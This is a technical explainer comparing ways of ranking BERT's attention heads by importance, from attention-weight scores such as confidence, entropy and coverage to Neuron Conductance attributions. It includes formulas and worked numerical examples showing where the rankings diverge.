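# Do attention weights and attribution methods such as Neuron Conductance rank BERT's attention heads alike?

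## What is an attention head, and what does it mean to rank heads by importance?

BERT is a neural network for analysing text that researchers at Google released in 2018. It is a Transformer, a type of network that relates the words of a passage to one another through an operation called attention. Many small units, the attention heads, carry out this operation side by side, and the standard version, BERT-base, has 144 of them. Some heads matter more to the model's output than others, and researchers have two main ways of working out which matter most. They can look at the attention weights, the numbers that set how much each head takes from each word, or they can use an attribution method such as Neuron Conductance, which traces a prediction back through the network and divides the credit for it among the network's parts.

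BERT is an old model, but models of its kind, which turn text into vectors instead of generating new text, remain central to search, classification and recognizing names, according to *Bekko Embedding* (2026), largely because they need little computation for their quality. *NeoMME* (2026) describes how ModernBERT, EuroBERT and mmBERT, all from 2025, update the family with longer inputs, newer components and more languages.

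### From text to prediction

Text enters BERT as a sequence of tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. The vocabulary in *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) has 30,000 tokens. Each sequence starts with a special classification token, CLS, and ends with a separator token, SEP. When the input is a pair of texts, such as a question and a passage, another SEP stands between them. The model assigns each token a vector that encodes the token itself, its position and the text it belongs to. In BERT-base, each vector is a list of 768 numbers, and the vectors pass through 12 layers with 12 heads each. Every layer takes in and outputs one vector per token.

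Training has two stages. In pre-training, Devlin and colleagues selected 15% of the tokens in a large body of books and Wikipedia articles, masked most of these, and trained the model to predict the originals. The model also learned to judge whether one text followed another in the source. In fine-tuning, a developer adapts the model to a particular task, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The only addition is a small classifier that reads the final vector at the CLS position. Training on labelled examples then adjusts the classifier and the rest of the model together.

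Where the classifier gets its input matters for any ranking of heads, because a head can affect the prediction only through what reaches the CLS position by the end of the last layer. In the twelfth layer, which is the last, a head's output at other positions cannot affect the prediction, because the classifier doesn't use those vectors.

### One head, step by step

All the heads in a layer receive the same vectors, but each has its own learned parameters. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), the paper that introduced the Transformer, defines the calculation each head performs. For each position $i$, the head multiplies the incoming vector $x_i$ by three matrices to get a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. In BERT-base, each of these has 64 numbers because the width of 768 is divided equally among 12 heads. The head uses the queries and keys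 only to compute the attention weights, and its output is a sum of the value vectors multiplied by those weights.

The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ by taking their dot product, and divides by the square root of the key's length $d_k$ to keep the numbers in a workable range:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

A softmax function then turns these scores into attention weights:

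$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l}\exp(s_{il})}$$

The attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ is the share of position $i$'s mix that comes from position $j$. The weights for one position form a row, all of them are positive, and each row sums to one. A head therefore has no way of attending to nothing: weight that it takes away from one token has to go to another. (Many papers, among them Hao, Dong and colleagues (2020), in *Self-Attention Attribution*, call the attention weight the "attention score", which is easy to confuse with $s_{ij}$.)

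Finally, the head uses the weights to mix the value vectors:

$$o_i = \sum_{j} \alpha_{ij} v_j$$

The result $o_i$ is the head output at position $i$. For example, suppose the input has three tokens and the scores for one position are 2, 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the three value vectors are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the head output is about (0.76, 0.33).

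The layer still has to combine its 12 heads. It joins their outputs end to end and multiplies the result by one more learned matrix, the output projection. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, use an equivalent form in which each head has its own slice $W^{(h)}$ of that matrix and the layer simply adds up the results. The layer also adds its own input back in, through what is known as the residual connection, and rescales the total (layer normalization):

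$$x_i' = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\Big(x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{12} W^{(h)} o_i^{(h)}\Big)$$

A small feed-forward network, which treats each position separately and has a residual connection of its own, completes the layer.

In this formula, a head is one term in a sum of thirteen. If a researcher deletes that term, the other eleven heads and the layer's input remain, which is why a Transformer can lose heads and keep working. The formula also shows that an attention weight affects the prediction only indirectly, through the value vectors, the output projection, the sum with everything else in the layer, and all the later layers.

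Ranking the heads is also difficult in practice because each head's attention weights must be reduced to one number, and there are several reasonable ways to do this. For an input of 128 tokens, a single head computes 128 × 128 = 16,384 attention weights, and BERT-base as a whole computes about 2.4 million.

### Attribution, baseline and ablation

An attribution method divides a model's output among its inputs, or among units inside the network, according to how much each contributed. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) starts with attributions that give each input feature one number, and extends the idea to hidden units. An attribution can be negative, which means that the word or unit counted against the class the model chose.

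A contribution must be measured against something, and many methods use a baseline, a reference input that carries no information. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), which introduced integrated gradients, suggests an all-black picture for images and an embedding vector of zeros for text. The attributions account for the difference between the model's output at the baseline and its output for the actual input. The baseline can also be a state inside the network. Hao and colleagues, for instance, start from a layer in which no token attends to any other.

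Ablation is more direct. A researcher disables part of the model and measures how the output or the accuracy changes. Studies differ in how they disable a head. Michel and colleagues set the head's output to zero, which removes its term from the sum. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, instead gave every token the same weight, $1/L$ for an input of $L$ tokens, so the head still outputs the average of the value vectors but loses its selectivity. A head whose average output is useful but whose choice of tokens is not would look important in the first experiment and unimportant in the second.

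Ablation results complicate any simple notion of importance in two ways. First, removing a head can help. Kovaleva and colleagues found heads whose removal improved performance on every task they tried, and the best single removal improved it by between 0.1% and 1.2%. Second, the effect of removing a head depends on which heads remain. Michel and colleagues therefore call a head redundant "given the rest of the model" when masking it makes little difference. If two heads do the same job, removing either one barely changes performance because the other still does that job. A researcher who tests heads one at a time would rank both near the bottom, even if removing both would ruin the model.

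Researchers commonly use ablation to check attributions, but the two can disagree because ablation measures an altered model rather than the intact one that an attribution describes.

### Which tokens mattered, and which heads

Suppose a fine-tuned BERT labels the sentence "The film was not good" as negative. The tokens responsible might be "not" and "good", and the head responsible might be one in the ninth layer that combines information from those two words. People often confuse the question of which tokens were responsible with the question of which heads were, because attention weights seem relevant to both.

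Most of the published dispute over attention is about tokens. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that attention weights are a poor guide to which inputs drove a prediction, and others replied. Bastings and Filippova (2020) reviewed the exchange in *The elephant in the interpretability room* and noted that it mostly concerned simple recurrent text classifiers with a single attention mechanism, which have no heads to rank. They saw no good reason to use attention weights to find the important tokens, since other methods exist for exactly that purpose, but they called the study of what attention heads do a perfectly justified research goal.

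By the middle layers of BERT, the vector at the position of "good" has already absorbed information from the other words, so a large attention weight on that position is not the same as a large weight on the word. This is a serious problem for working out which words mattered, but less of one for heads, because one can test whether a head's output changed the prediction without knowing which words that output came from. Arguments and evidence for or against attention weights as a guide to tokens therefore do not automatically apply to heads, and finding out whether attention and attribution rank BERT's heads alike requires evidence about heads.

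### One prediction or a whole dataset

A head can be important to a single prediction or to the model's behaviour in general. Reviews such as Karimi and Rezaeian (2026), in *Explainability in transformer-based models*, call explanations of the first kind local and those of the second kind global. Researchers usually get a global score by averaging a head's local scores over many inputs. Hao and colleagues used 200 held-out examples for their head scores.

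The method of averaging matters because a head can raise the output on some inputs and lower it on others. If a head raises the output by 0.3 on half of the inputs and lowers it by 0.3 on the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affected every prediction. Michel and colleagues therefore take absolute values before averaging, a step they describe as crucial.

This happens in real models. In *Influence Score and Transformers interpretability*, Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) studied DeBERTa, a 12-layer relative of BERT, which a developer had trained to detect prompt injection (text that tries to hijack a language model's instructions). They scored each head on each input, with positive scores for a push towards "injection" and negative scores for a push towards "benign". Among the harmless prompts that the classifier correctly let through, the same head in the last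 layer had both the strongest average push towards "injection" (0.06) and the strongest towards "benign" (−0.04). Averaging its scores over all inputs would hide most of this, and ranking heads by absolute score would hide the direction of the push.

A global ranking is also specific to a task. Hao and colleagues found that head scores correlated strongly between three datasets that all involve comparing the meaning of two sentences, but that different heads were important for sentiment classification. JadAllah, Akhter and colleagues (August 2026) reported even more variation in *Importance Scoring of Transformer Attention Heads in Learning Tabular Data*, for a 48-head Transformer trained on 40 tabular datasets. A ranking therefore applies only to a given fine-tuned model and a given sample of data, and a fair comparison between two scoring methods has to hold both fixed.

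### Why rank heads at all

Some researchers want to explain predictions, including mistaken ones. A developer investigating false alarms in the classifier studied by Bouger and colleagues could start with the last-layer head that pushed toward both labels on harmless prompts. Its average injection-side score was 0.13 when the classifier raised a false alarm, about twice its score on the prompts that the classifier correctly let through.

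Other researchers look for heads with a recognisable job. Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each head of pre-trained BERT as a rule that links a word to whichever other word gets the most weight. One head in the eighth layer linked direct objects to their verbs with 86.8% accuracy, compared with 40.0% for the best rule based on distance alone. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, ranked the heads of a translation Transformer by importance and examined the top ones. Some attended to neighbouring words, some followed grammatical relations and one picked out rare words. But having a recognisable job does not prove that a head is important. Kovaleva and colleagues identified two BERT heads that seemed to track which words play which role in an event, and disabling either one did not lower accuracy on any of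 their tasks.

Head rankings are most commonly used in practice for pruning, which means removing heads to make a model smaller and faster. Voita and colleagues removed 38 of the 48 heads in the encoder of their translation model, with some further training, and lost only 0.15 points of BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality. Michel and colleagues removed up to 40% of BERT's heads with no further training and no noticeable loss, though performance fell sharply beyond that. More recently, *Entropy Meets Importance* (Choi, Son and colleagues, 2025) combines a gradient-based score with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention to prune BERT. In the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), roughly one head per hidden feature of the data is enough, which may help explain why so many heads can be removed.

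These uses require accuracy in different parts of the ranking. Someone pruning a model needs to know which heads matter least, and can tolerate errors in the order of the top ten. Explaining a prediction requires the top of the ranking to be right, and errors near the bottom are tolerable. Two methods could therefore agree well enough for pruning but still identify different heads as responsible for a prediction.

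## How can attention weights be turned into one score per head?

The obvious way to score a head from its attention weights is to average them, but the average is the same for every head. On an input of $n$ tokens, a head's weights form an $n \times n$ matrix in which each row sums to one. The $n$ rows together sum to $n$, and there are $n^2$ weights, so the mean is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij} = \frac{n}{n^2} = \frac{1}{n}$$

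The mean attention weight can't rank heads, because each row of a head's attention matrix sums to 1, which makes the mean $1/n$ for every head on an input of $n$ tokens. On a 128-token input, for example, all 144 heads of BERT-base have a mean weight of 1/128. Averaging over a dataset doesn't help, because every head sees the same inputs and gets the same mean on each. The columns can have different sums, so *Unmasking Backdoors* (2025), a method for detecting hidden triggers planted in language models, can rank tokens by the total attention they receive.

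Some researchers nevertheless rank heads by average attention. Hao and colleagues compared their attribution method with a baseline that prunes heads by "their average attention scores", but they give no formula for the average. If the average includes every weight, all heads get the same score and only rounding error determines their order. The baseline was therefore either close to random pruning or based on an average that left out some of the weights.

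Leaving weights out does break the tie, but the result then depends on what is missing. Without the diagonal (each token's attention to itself), the mean of the remaining weights is

$$\frac{n - \sum_i \alpha_{ii}}{n(n-1)}$$

which ranks heads by how little their tokens attend to themselves. Without the SEP columns, the mean ranks heads by how little attention goes to SEP. Keeping only the CLS row achieves nothing by itself, since that row also sums to one. Rescaling the remaining weights so that each row sums to one again restores the tie. The gene-expression Transformer of Zhang, Hasib and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer for Gene Expression Modeling (T-GEM)*, shows this neatly: it leaves out the diagonal before the softmax, so the mean off-diagonal weight is $1/(n-1)$ for every head.

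### Confidence and entropy

A useful score has to measure how a head distributes its attention, since the total is fixed. Voita and colleagues proposed confidence, the average over positions of the largest weight in each row:

$$\mathrm{conf}(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{j}\,\alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$$

The average maximum weight ranges from $1/n$, for a head that spreads its attention evenly over $n$ tokens, to 1, for a head that always puts all its attention on a single token. Using it to score heads assumes that a head which concentrates on one token is probably doing something specific and useful. Voita and colleagues proposed this as an intuition, then tested it against another measure of importance. In their translation models, every head that reliably pointed to a neighbouring word had an average maximum weight above 0.8.

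They left out the end-of-sentence symbol because they did not consider it a real token. Lee, Lee and Kang (2021), in *AUBER*, used confidence as a baseline for pruning BERT-base. They described it as the average of the maximum attention weight and did not mention excluding special tokens. Excluding them makes a large difference in BERT, as the example below shows.

Confidence ignores everything except the largest weight. A head that splits its attention equally between two tokens scores 0.5, and so does one that gives half to a single token and scatters the rest over a hundred others. Attention entropy uses the whole row:

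$$H(h) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_{ij}^{(h)}\log\alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$$

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is measured in nats. It is 0 when each row puts all its weight on one token, and at its maximum, $\log n$, when each row spreads its weight evenly over all $n$ tokens. The two heads just described have entropies of 0.69 and 3.00. Raising $e$ to the entropy of a row gives a rough count of the tokens that share the attention, here 2 and 20.

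Researchers disagree about whether low entropy marks an important head. Guo and Sheridan (2026), in *Greedy-Gnorm*, say that pruning work usually assumes low-entropy heads are important because they are focused. Choi and colleagues' combined score also favours low-entropy heads, but one of the baselines they test removes the most concentrated heads first. Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, treat low entropy as a possible sign that a head is inactive, because a head can concentrate on a token whose value vector is close to zero and so output almost nothing. They don't treat very high entropy as a sign of inactivity, because diffuse heads are common in early layers, which tend to matter. Zhang and colleagues' result from a gene-expression model is consistent with that choice. The model's first layer had the broadest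 attention, and removing that layer cut accuracy from 94.9% to 57.5%.

Entropy measures how focused a head is, and whoever builds the ranking has to decide whether the most or least focused heads rank first. The same is true of confidence, though researchers have mostly taken high confidence to mean importance.

Kim, Besacier and colleagues (2021), in *Do Multilingual Neural Machine Translation Models Contain Language Pair Specific Attention Heads?*, tried two further scores. Variance measures how far apart in the sentence a head's targets are:

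$$\mathrm{var}(h) = -\sum_i\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(\mu_i - j)^2, \qquad \mu_i = \sum_j j\,\alpha_{ij}$$

The minus sign gives heads with tightly grouped targets the higher scores. A head that divides its attention between the previous and the next word does well, while one that divides it between two words a hundred positions apart does badly, although both have a confidence of 0.5. Coverage is the sum of the squared column totals:

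$$\mathrm{cov}(h) = \sum_j\Big(\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\Big)^2$$

Coverage is lowest, at $n$, when every token receives the same total attention, and highest, at $n^2$, when all positions attend to the same token. A head in which each token attends only to itself has the same coverage as a head that spreads its attention evenly, but the first has a confidence of 1 and the second has a confidence of $1/n$. In their translation model, Kim and colleagues found that variance and confidence mostly picked out the same heads, while coverage picked out different ones. They also doubted that variance and coverage suit self-attention, because they had adapted both from measures of attention between a source sentence and its translation.

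### Attention from CLS, and attention to chosen tokens

All these scores give every row equal weight, although in the last layer only the CLS row can affect the prediction. On a 128-token input, an average over all rows of a last-layer head is therefore 127 parts irrelevant to one part relevant. The alternative is to compute confidence or entropy from the CLS row alone:

$$H_{\mathrm{CLS}}(h) = -\sum_j \alpha_{\mathrm{CLS},j}^{(h)}\log\alpha_{\mathrm{CLS},j}^{(h)}$$

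Clark and colleagues measured the entropy of attention from the CLS token in pre-trained BERT, using Wikipedia passages of up to 128 tokens. In most layers, the average entropy was close to the average for attention from all tokens. In the last layer, it was 3.89 nats, which is the entropy of attention spread evenly over about 49 tokens. They attributed this broad attention to BERT's pre-training, in which the final CLS vector has to summarize the whole input.

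A CLS-only score assumes that a head matters only through what it brings directly to CLS. That is true by construction in the last layer, but in earlier layers a head can change another token's vector and a later head can carry that change to CLS, in which case the score misses the earlier head.

The other option is to measure how much attention goes to a chosen class of tokens $C$:

$$a_C(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j\in C}\alpha_{ij}^{(h)}$$

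The class might be SEP, punctuation, or the word before the current one. Attention to CLS, a column of the matrix, is easy to confuse with attention from CLS, which is a row. Clark and colleagues found four heads that put more than half of their attention on the previous token and five that did the same for the next token. In layers 6 to 10, SEP received over half of all attention, whereas an even spread would give the two SEPs in a 128-token passage 1/64 together.

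This score depends on a prior belief about which tokens matter. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues measured the average weight that heads in generative language models put on the first token, and found that it varied a lot with the data. A high value is a common sign that a head is inactive. To flag 15% of the heads in one version of OLMo 2 as inactive, they needed a threshold of 0.077 on one benchmark and 0.265 on another. Most of the flagged heads were in late layers on the first benchmark, while many were in early layers on the second.

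Two scores can also disagree when they are computed from the same weights and meant to detect the same thing. Average entropy and first-token weight both flag heads whose attention is too concentrated. When Sandoval-Segura and colleagues set each score to flag about 10% of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B, fewer than a fifth of the heads flagged by entropy were also flagged by first-token weight, compared with about a tenth expected by chance.

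### An example with three tokens

Suppose the input is CLS, "good", SEP. Head A puts all its weight on SEP from every position, and head B spreads its weight evenly. (A softmax never gives exactly zero, but it can come very close.)

| Score | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean weight | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Confidence | 1 | 1/3 |
| Entropy (nats) | 0 | 1.099 |
| Coverage | 9 | 3 |
| Confidence, SEP dropped as a target | 0 | 1/3 |

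The mean is the same for both heads. Confidence ranks A first, and so does entropy if low entropy is taken to mean importance, as it usually is. If SEP is excluded as a target, A's confidence falls to 0 while B's stays at 1/3, so the confidence ranking reverses even though neither head has changed.

Dropping SEP affects entropy differently. With only the first two columns left, A's entropy is still 0, so A still looks perfectly focused even though none of its attention remains. Rescaling the remaining weights doesn't solve the problem either. Suppose A's weights are really 0.015, 0.005 and 0.98. Without SEP, the first two become 0.75 and 0.25 after rescaling, and A again scores higher than B, 0.75 to 0.5, based on only 2% of its attention. Some entropy variants in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of reasoning models, rescale this way after keeping only the largest weights or the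 first 256 positions.

A score can also drop a token either as a position that attends or as a target. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), on protein language models, is unusually clear about its choice. Its entropy score skips the rows of the start and end tokens but keeps their columns. Under that rule, head A would keep its entropy of 0 and its confidence of 1.

In BERT, whether the score counts attention to SEP can move whole layers up or down the ranking. If a head gives SEP 60% of its attention on average, its confidence without SEP cannot exceed 0.4. In layers 6 to 10 of pre-trained BERT, more than half of the attention goes to SEP, so the average head there must score below 0.5 without SEP, however sharply it selects among the real words. Fine-tuning changes these amounts. According to *A Primer in BERTology* (2020), a survey of research on BERT, both CLS and SEP get a lot of attention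 after fine-tuning, but how much depends on the task.

### Length, padding and rounding

Longer inputs raise entropy and lower confidence even when the gaps between a head's token scores stay the same. Suppose that, before the softmax, head C scores one token 5 points above all the others, and head D scores two tokens 12 points above the others.

| Input length | C: confidence | C: entropy | C: entropy ÷ log n | D: confidence | D: entropy | D: entropy ÷ log n |
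|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 128 | 0.54 | 2.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| 512 | 0.23 | 5.37 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.11 |

On 16 tokens, C is the more focused head by both entropy and confidence. On 128 tokens, it is more focused only by confidence, and on 512 tokens it is less focused by both scores. Kim and colleagues also found in practice that their confidence patterns changed with sentence length.

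The common remedy is to divide entropy by its maximum, $\log n$, as Choi and colleagues do, which puts inputs of different lengths on the same scale from 0 to 1. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), for example, compares one dataset with 4 blocks of features and another with 35, whose maximum entropies differ by a factor of about 2.6. But dividing by $\log n$ can't change the order of two heads on inputs of the same length, and it doesn't fully remove the effect of length. *LM-Infinite* (2023) proves that if all scores lie between $-B$ and $B$, entropy is at least $\log n - 2B$. Divided by $\log n$, that lower bound approaches 1 as the input grows, so every such head eventually looks diffuse. Head C is much of the way to that point at 512 tokens, BERT's limit, while head D would need inputs of many thousands. A comparison of head rankings should therefore use the same inputs for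 every score, and it's worth checking whether the order holds for short and long inputs separately.

Entropy also has to be computed for each row before the results are averaged. If each of three tokens attends only to itself, every row has an entropy of 0, but the average of the three rows is an even spread with an entropy of 1.099. Choi and colleagues warn against pooling rows this way, and *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* gives the same warning about averaging matrices across inputs.

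Padding causes a similar error. To process several texts at once, software adds padding tokens to the shorter ones until all are the same length. A mask keeps real tokens from attending to the padding, but in typical implementations the padding positions still produce rows. If a 12-token sentence is padded to 128 tokens, 116 of its 128 rows are meaningless, and an average over all of them mostly reflects padding. Dividing by $\log 128$ instead of $\log 12$ would also give a head that attends equally to all 12 real tokens a normalized entropy of 0.51 instead of 1. Choi and colleagues leave out the padding and use the real length, as does *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023), which measures attention entropy in work on fairness.

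Finally, a weight that the computer rounds to zero makes the entropy formula ask for the logarithm of zero. The result is an undefined value that spoils the average for the whole head. Guo and Sheridan attribute this to attention that spreads thinly over long inputs. In BERT, length alone is not enough, since an even spread over 512 tokens still gives weights of about 0.002. Exact zeros come from large gaps between scores (about 17 points in 16-bit arithmetic, roughly 100 in 32-bit) and from the padding mask. Guo and Sheridan's remedy is to add a small constant $\varepsilon$ to every weight:

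$$H_\varepsilon = -\sum_j(\alpha_{ij}+\varepsilon)\log(\alpha_{ij}+\varepsilon)$$

They show that adding $\varepsilon$ to each attention weight before computing entropy preserves the order of heads if $\varepsilon$ is small enough. With $\varepsilon = 10^{-4}$ and 512 tokens, this adds 0.47 nats to the score of a head that attends to a single token but only 0.27 to one that attends equally to all 512, which could swap two heads with similar scores. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* uses $10^{-12}$, which avoids that problem but rounds to zero in 16-bit arithmetic, so it no longer prevents taking the logarithm of zero.

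## How does Neuron Conductance score a head?

Neuron Conductance calculates how much of a change in the model's prediction passed through each hidden unit, and a head's score is the sum over its units. The method extends integrated gradients, which divides the same change among the model's inputs. Unlike scores based only on attention weights, conductance takes into account what the model does with those weights afterwards.

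### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input feature changes slightly. As a measure of importance, it fails where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, so a score based on it would give $x$ a score of zero, even though $x$ is the only input and increasing it from 0 to 2 raised the output from 0 to 1.

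Integrated gradients avoids this by adding up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output for one class, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual input. In BERT, the features $x_i$ are the numbers in the token embeddings, because the path passes through intermediate values, which words don't have. A 128-token input to BERT-base has 128 × 768 = 98,304 features.

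The attributions have a property called completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the two outputs:

$$\sum_i \mathrm{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

A small step $d\alpha$ along the path from the baseline to the input changes each feature by $(x_i - x'_i)\,d\alpha$. The resulting change in $F$ is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the gradient of $F$ with respect to that feature. Adding up all the steps gives the whole change in $F$, so if a sentiment classifier outputs 0.1 for the baseline and 0.9 for a review, the attributions sum to 0.8.

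The straight-line path is a choice, and other paths can give different attributions. For example, consider $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$ because it is the smaller number along the whole line. A method that switches the features on one at a time and averages over both orders gives each feature half. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* proves that the straight line is the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike, but describes the preference between these two answers as somewhat subjective. Later proofs also single out integrated gradients, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that each of these proofs fixes the type of method and the path in advance.

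### From inputs to hidden units

Suppose that everything the model computes from its input passes through one hidden layer. By the chain rule, the gradient for input $i$ is then a sum over the units $y$ of that layer:

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_i} = \sum_y \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}$$

Substituting this into the formula for integrated gradients splits each input's attribution into one part per hidden unit. Dhamdhere and colleagues call each part the conductance of $y$ for input $i$:

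$$\mathrm{Cond}_i^y(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

A unit's total conductance is its conductance summed over all inputs. The total is zero if the input never changes the unit or if the unit never affects the output.

A small example shows why the path matters for hidden units too. Let the network compute $y = 2x$ and then $z = \min(y, 1)$, with an input of $x = 1$ and a baseline of 0. At the input, $y$ is 2 and $z$ has been stuck at 1 since $y$ passed 1, so the gradient of $z$ with respect to $y$ is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the activation, a common shortcut, also gives 0. Along the path, however, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, and $y$ changes at a rate of 2 throughout:

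$$\mathrm{Cond}^y = (1 - 0)\left(\int_0^{1/2} 1 \cdot 2\,d\alpha + \int_{1/2}^{1} 0 \cdot 2\,d\alpha\right) = 1$$

The unit gets credit for the whole change in $z$. Dhamdhere and colleagues print the function as $\max(y, 1)$ in both their 2018 preprint and the 2019 published version, but they describe $z$ as saturated at 1 with a gradient of 0, which is true only of $\min(y, 1)$. With the maximum, the conductance would still be 1, but the gradient at the input would also be 1, so the example would no longer illustrate saturation.

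Conductance as first written was slow to compute. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, showed that the total has a simpler form. Summing over the inputs turns the second factor into the rate at which the unit itself changes along the path:

$$\mathrm{Cond}^y(x) = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\,\frac{dy}{d\alpha}\,d\alpha \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\partial F}{\partial y}\Big|_k\,(y_k - y_{k-1})$$

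In practice, a program moves the input from the baseline to its actual value in $m$ steps. It multiplies the unit's change at each step by the gradient of the output with respect to the unit, and adds up the products. With five steps in the example above, $y$ rises by 0.4 at each step and the gradients are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, so the estimate is 0.8. With more steps, the estimate approaches 1.

Conductance follows the path the hidden units' values take as the input changes, which is usually curved. Using a straight line between their first and last values gives a different score. In a counterexample from Dhamdhere and colleagues, the output is $x_1 x_2$, one hidden unit holds $x_1^2$ and another holds $x_2$. For an input of (1, 1) and a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives $x_1$ a score of one half, and conductance gives the $x_1^2$ unit the same score. A straight line through the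 hidden layer gives that unit only one third. Dhamdhere and colleagues report two thirds because they dropped a factor of one half. The distinction matters for heads because Hao and colleagues' self-attention attribution takes a straight path through the attention weights.

### One unit or a whole layer

Most people compute conductance with Captum, an open-source attribution library for PyTorch, which offers it in two forms. NeuronConductance takes one hidden unit and returns a number for every input feature. LayerConductance returns a single total for each unit in a layer. If $y$ is a unit in some head and the input is "The film was not good", NeuronConductance can show how much of the unit's effect came from "not", while LayerConductance gives only the unit's total effect. Summing a unit's NeuronConductance values over all input features gives its LayerConductance value, apart from small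 numerical differences.

Dhamdhere and colleagues used the breakdown by input to look for units that handle negation. In the sentence "this is not good", they found three units with high conductance for the words "not good". They then searched about 4,000 other sentences for ones where those units also had high conductance. Most of the sentences they found contained negation or a similar qualification, with a few errors.

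A head score needs only the totals, so LayerConductance is the practical choice. On a 128-token input, one head has 64 × 128 = 8,192 units, counting each position separately, and NeuronConductance needs a separate run for each. All 144 heads would take almost 1.2 million runs. Captum's documentation warns against passing NeuronConductance a sum of units as if it were a single unit. The calculation needs the gradient of the output with respect to the selected value, and a sum has no such gradient because the same change in the sum can come from different units with different effects on the output.

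Two different methods are called Neuron Integrated Gradients. Shrikumar and colleagues use the name for their fast form of total conductance. On Captum's *Neuron Attribution* page, it refers to a method that treats the hidden unit as the output and attributes the change in it to the inputs. In the saturation example, this second method gives 2 because $y$ rose from 0 to 2. It would give 2 even if $y$ had no effect on the rest of the network, so it can't measure a head's importance to a prediction.

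### From 64 units to one head

A head in BERT-base should be measured just before the output projection, because the projection mixes all 12 heads into every number it outputs. At that point, the layer has joined the 12 head outputs into one vector of 768 numbers per position. The first 64 numbers belong to the first head, the next 64 to the second, and so on. In Captum, a user can measure at this point by selecting the output projection as the layer and asking for attributions to its input.

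The head's score on one text is the sum over its 64 units and all $n$ positions, and its global score is the average over $N$ texts:

$$C_h(x) = \sum_{t=1}^{n}\sum_{d=64(h-1)+1}^{64h}\mathrm{Cond}^{(t,d)}(x), \qquad \bar{C}_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} C_h\big(x^{(k)}\big)$$

Dhamdhere and colleagues likewise added up the conductances of all the units in each filter of an image model. In *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling*, Rahimi, Nouri and Yaghoobzadeh (2026) instead summed over all the units at each position, without separating heads, to measure how much each position matters in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, Phi-2 and Llama-3. They chose conductance because attention weights do not reliably measure a contribution to the output. In the final layer, nearly all the conductance was at the last position, the only one used to predict the next word.

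In BERT's last layer, the gradient is zero at every position except CLS, so conductance automatically leaves out the attention rows for the other positions. An attention-based score has to exclude those rows explicitly.

### Signed sums and absolute values

Conductance can be negative, and the point at which a researcher drops the sign can change which head comes first. Suppose three heads have two units each, and a researcher measures them on two texts:

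| Head | Units, text 1 | Units, text 2 | Signed average | Absolute value of each text's sum, averaged | Absolute value of each unit, summed, then averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30, 0.10 | −0.25, −0.05 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| B | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| C | 0.60, −0.50 | 0.60, −0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.10 |

Head B ranks first if the researcher keeps the signs, because it raises the output a little on both texts. Head A ranks first if the researcher adds up the units' conductances within each text and then takes the absolute value of each sum, because it has the largest effect on each prediction, though in opposite directions. Head C ranks first if the researcher takes the absolute value of each unit's conductance before adding, even though its two units mostly cancel out.

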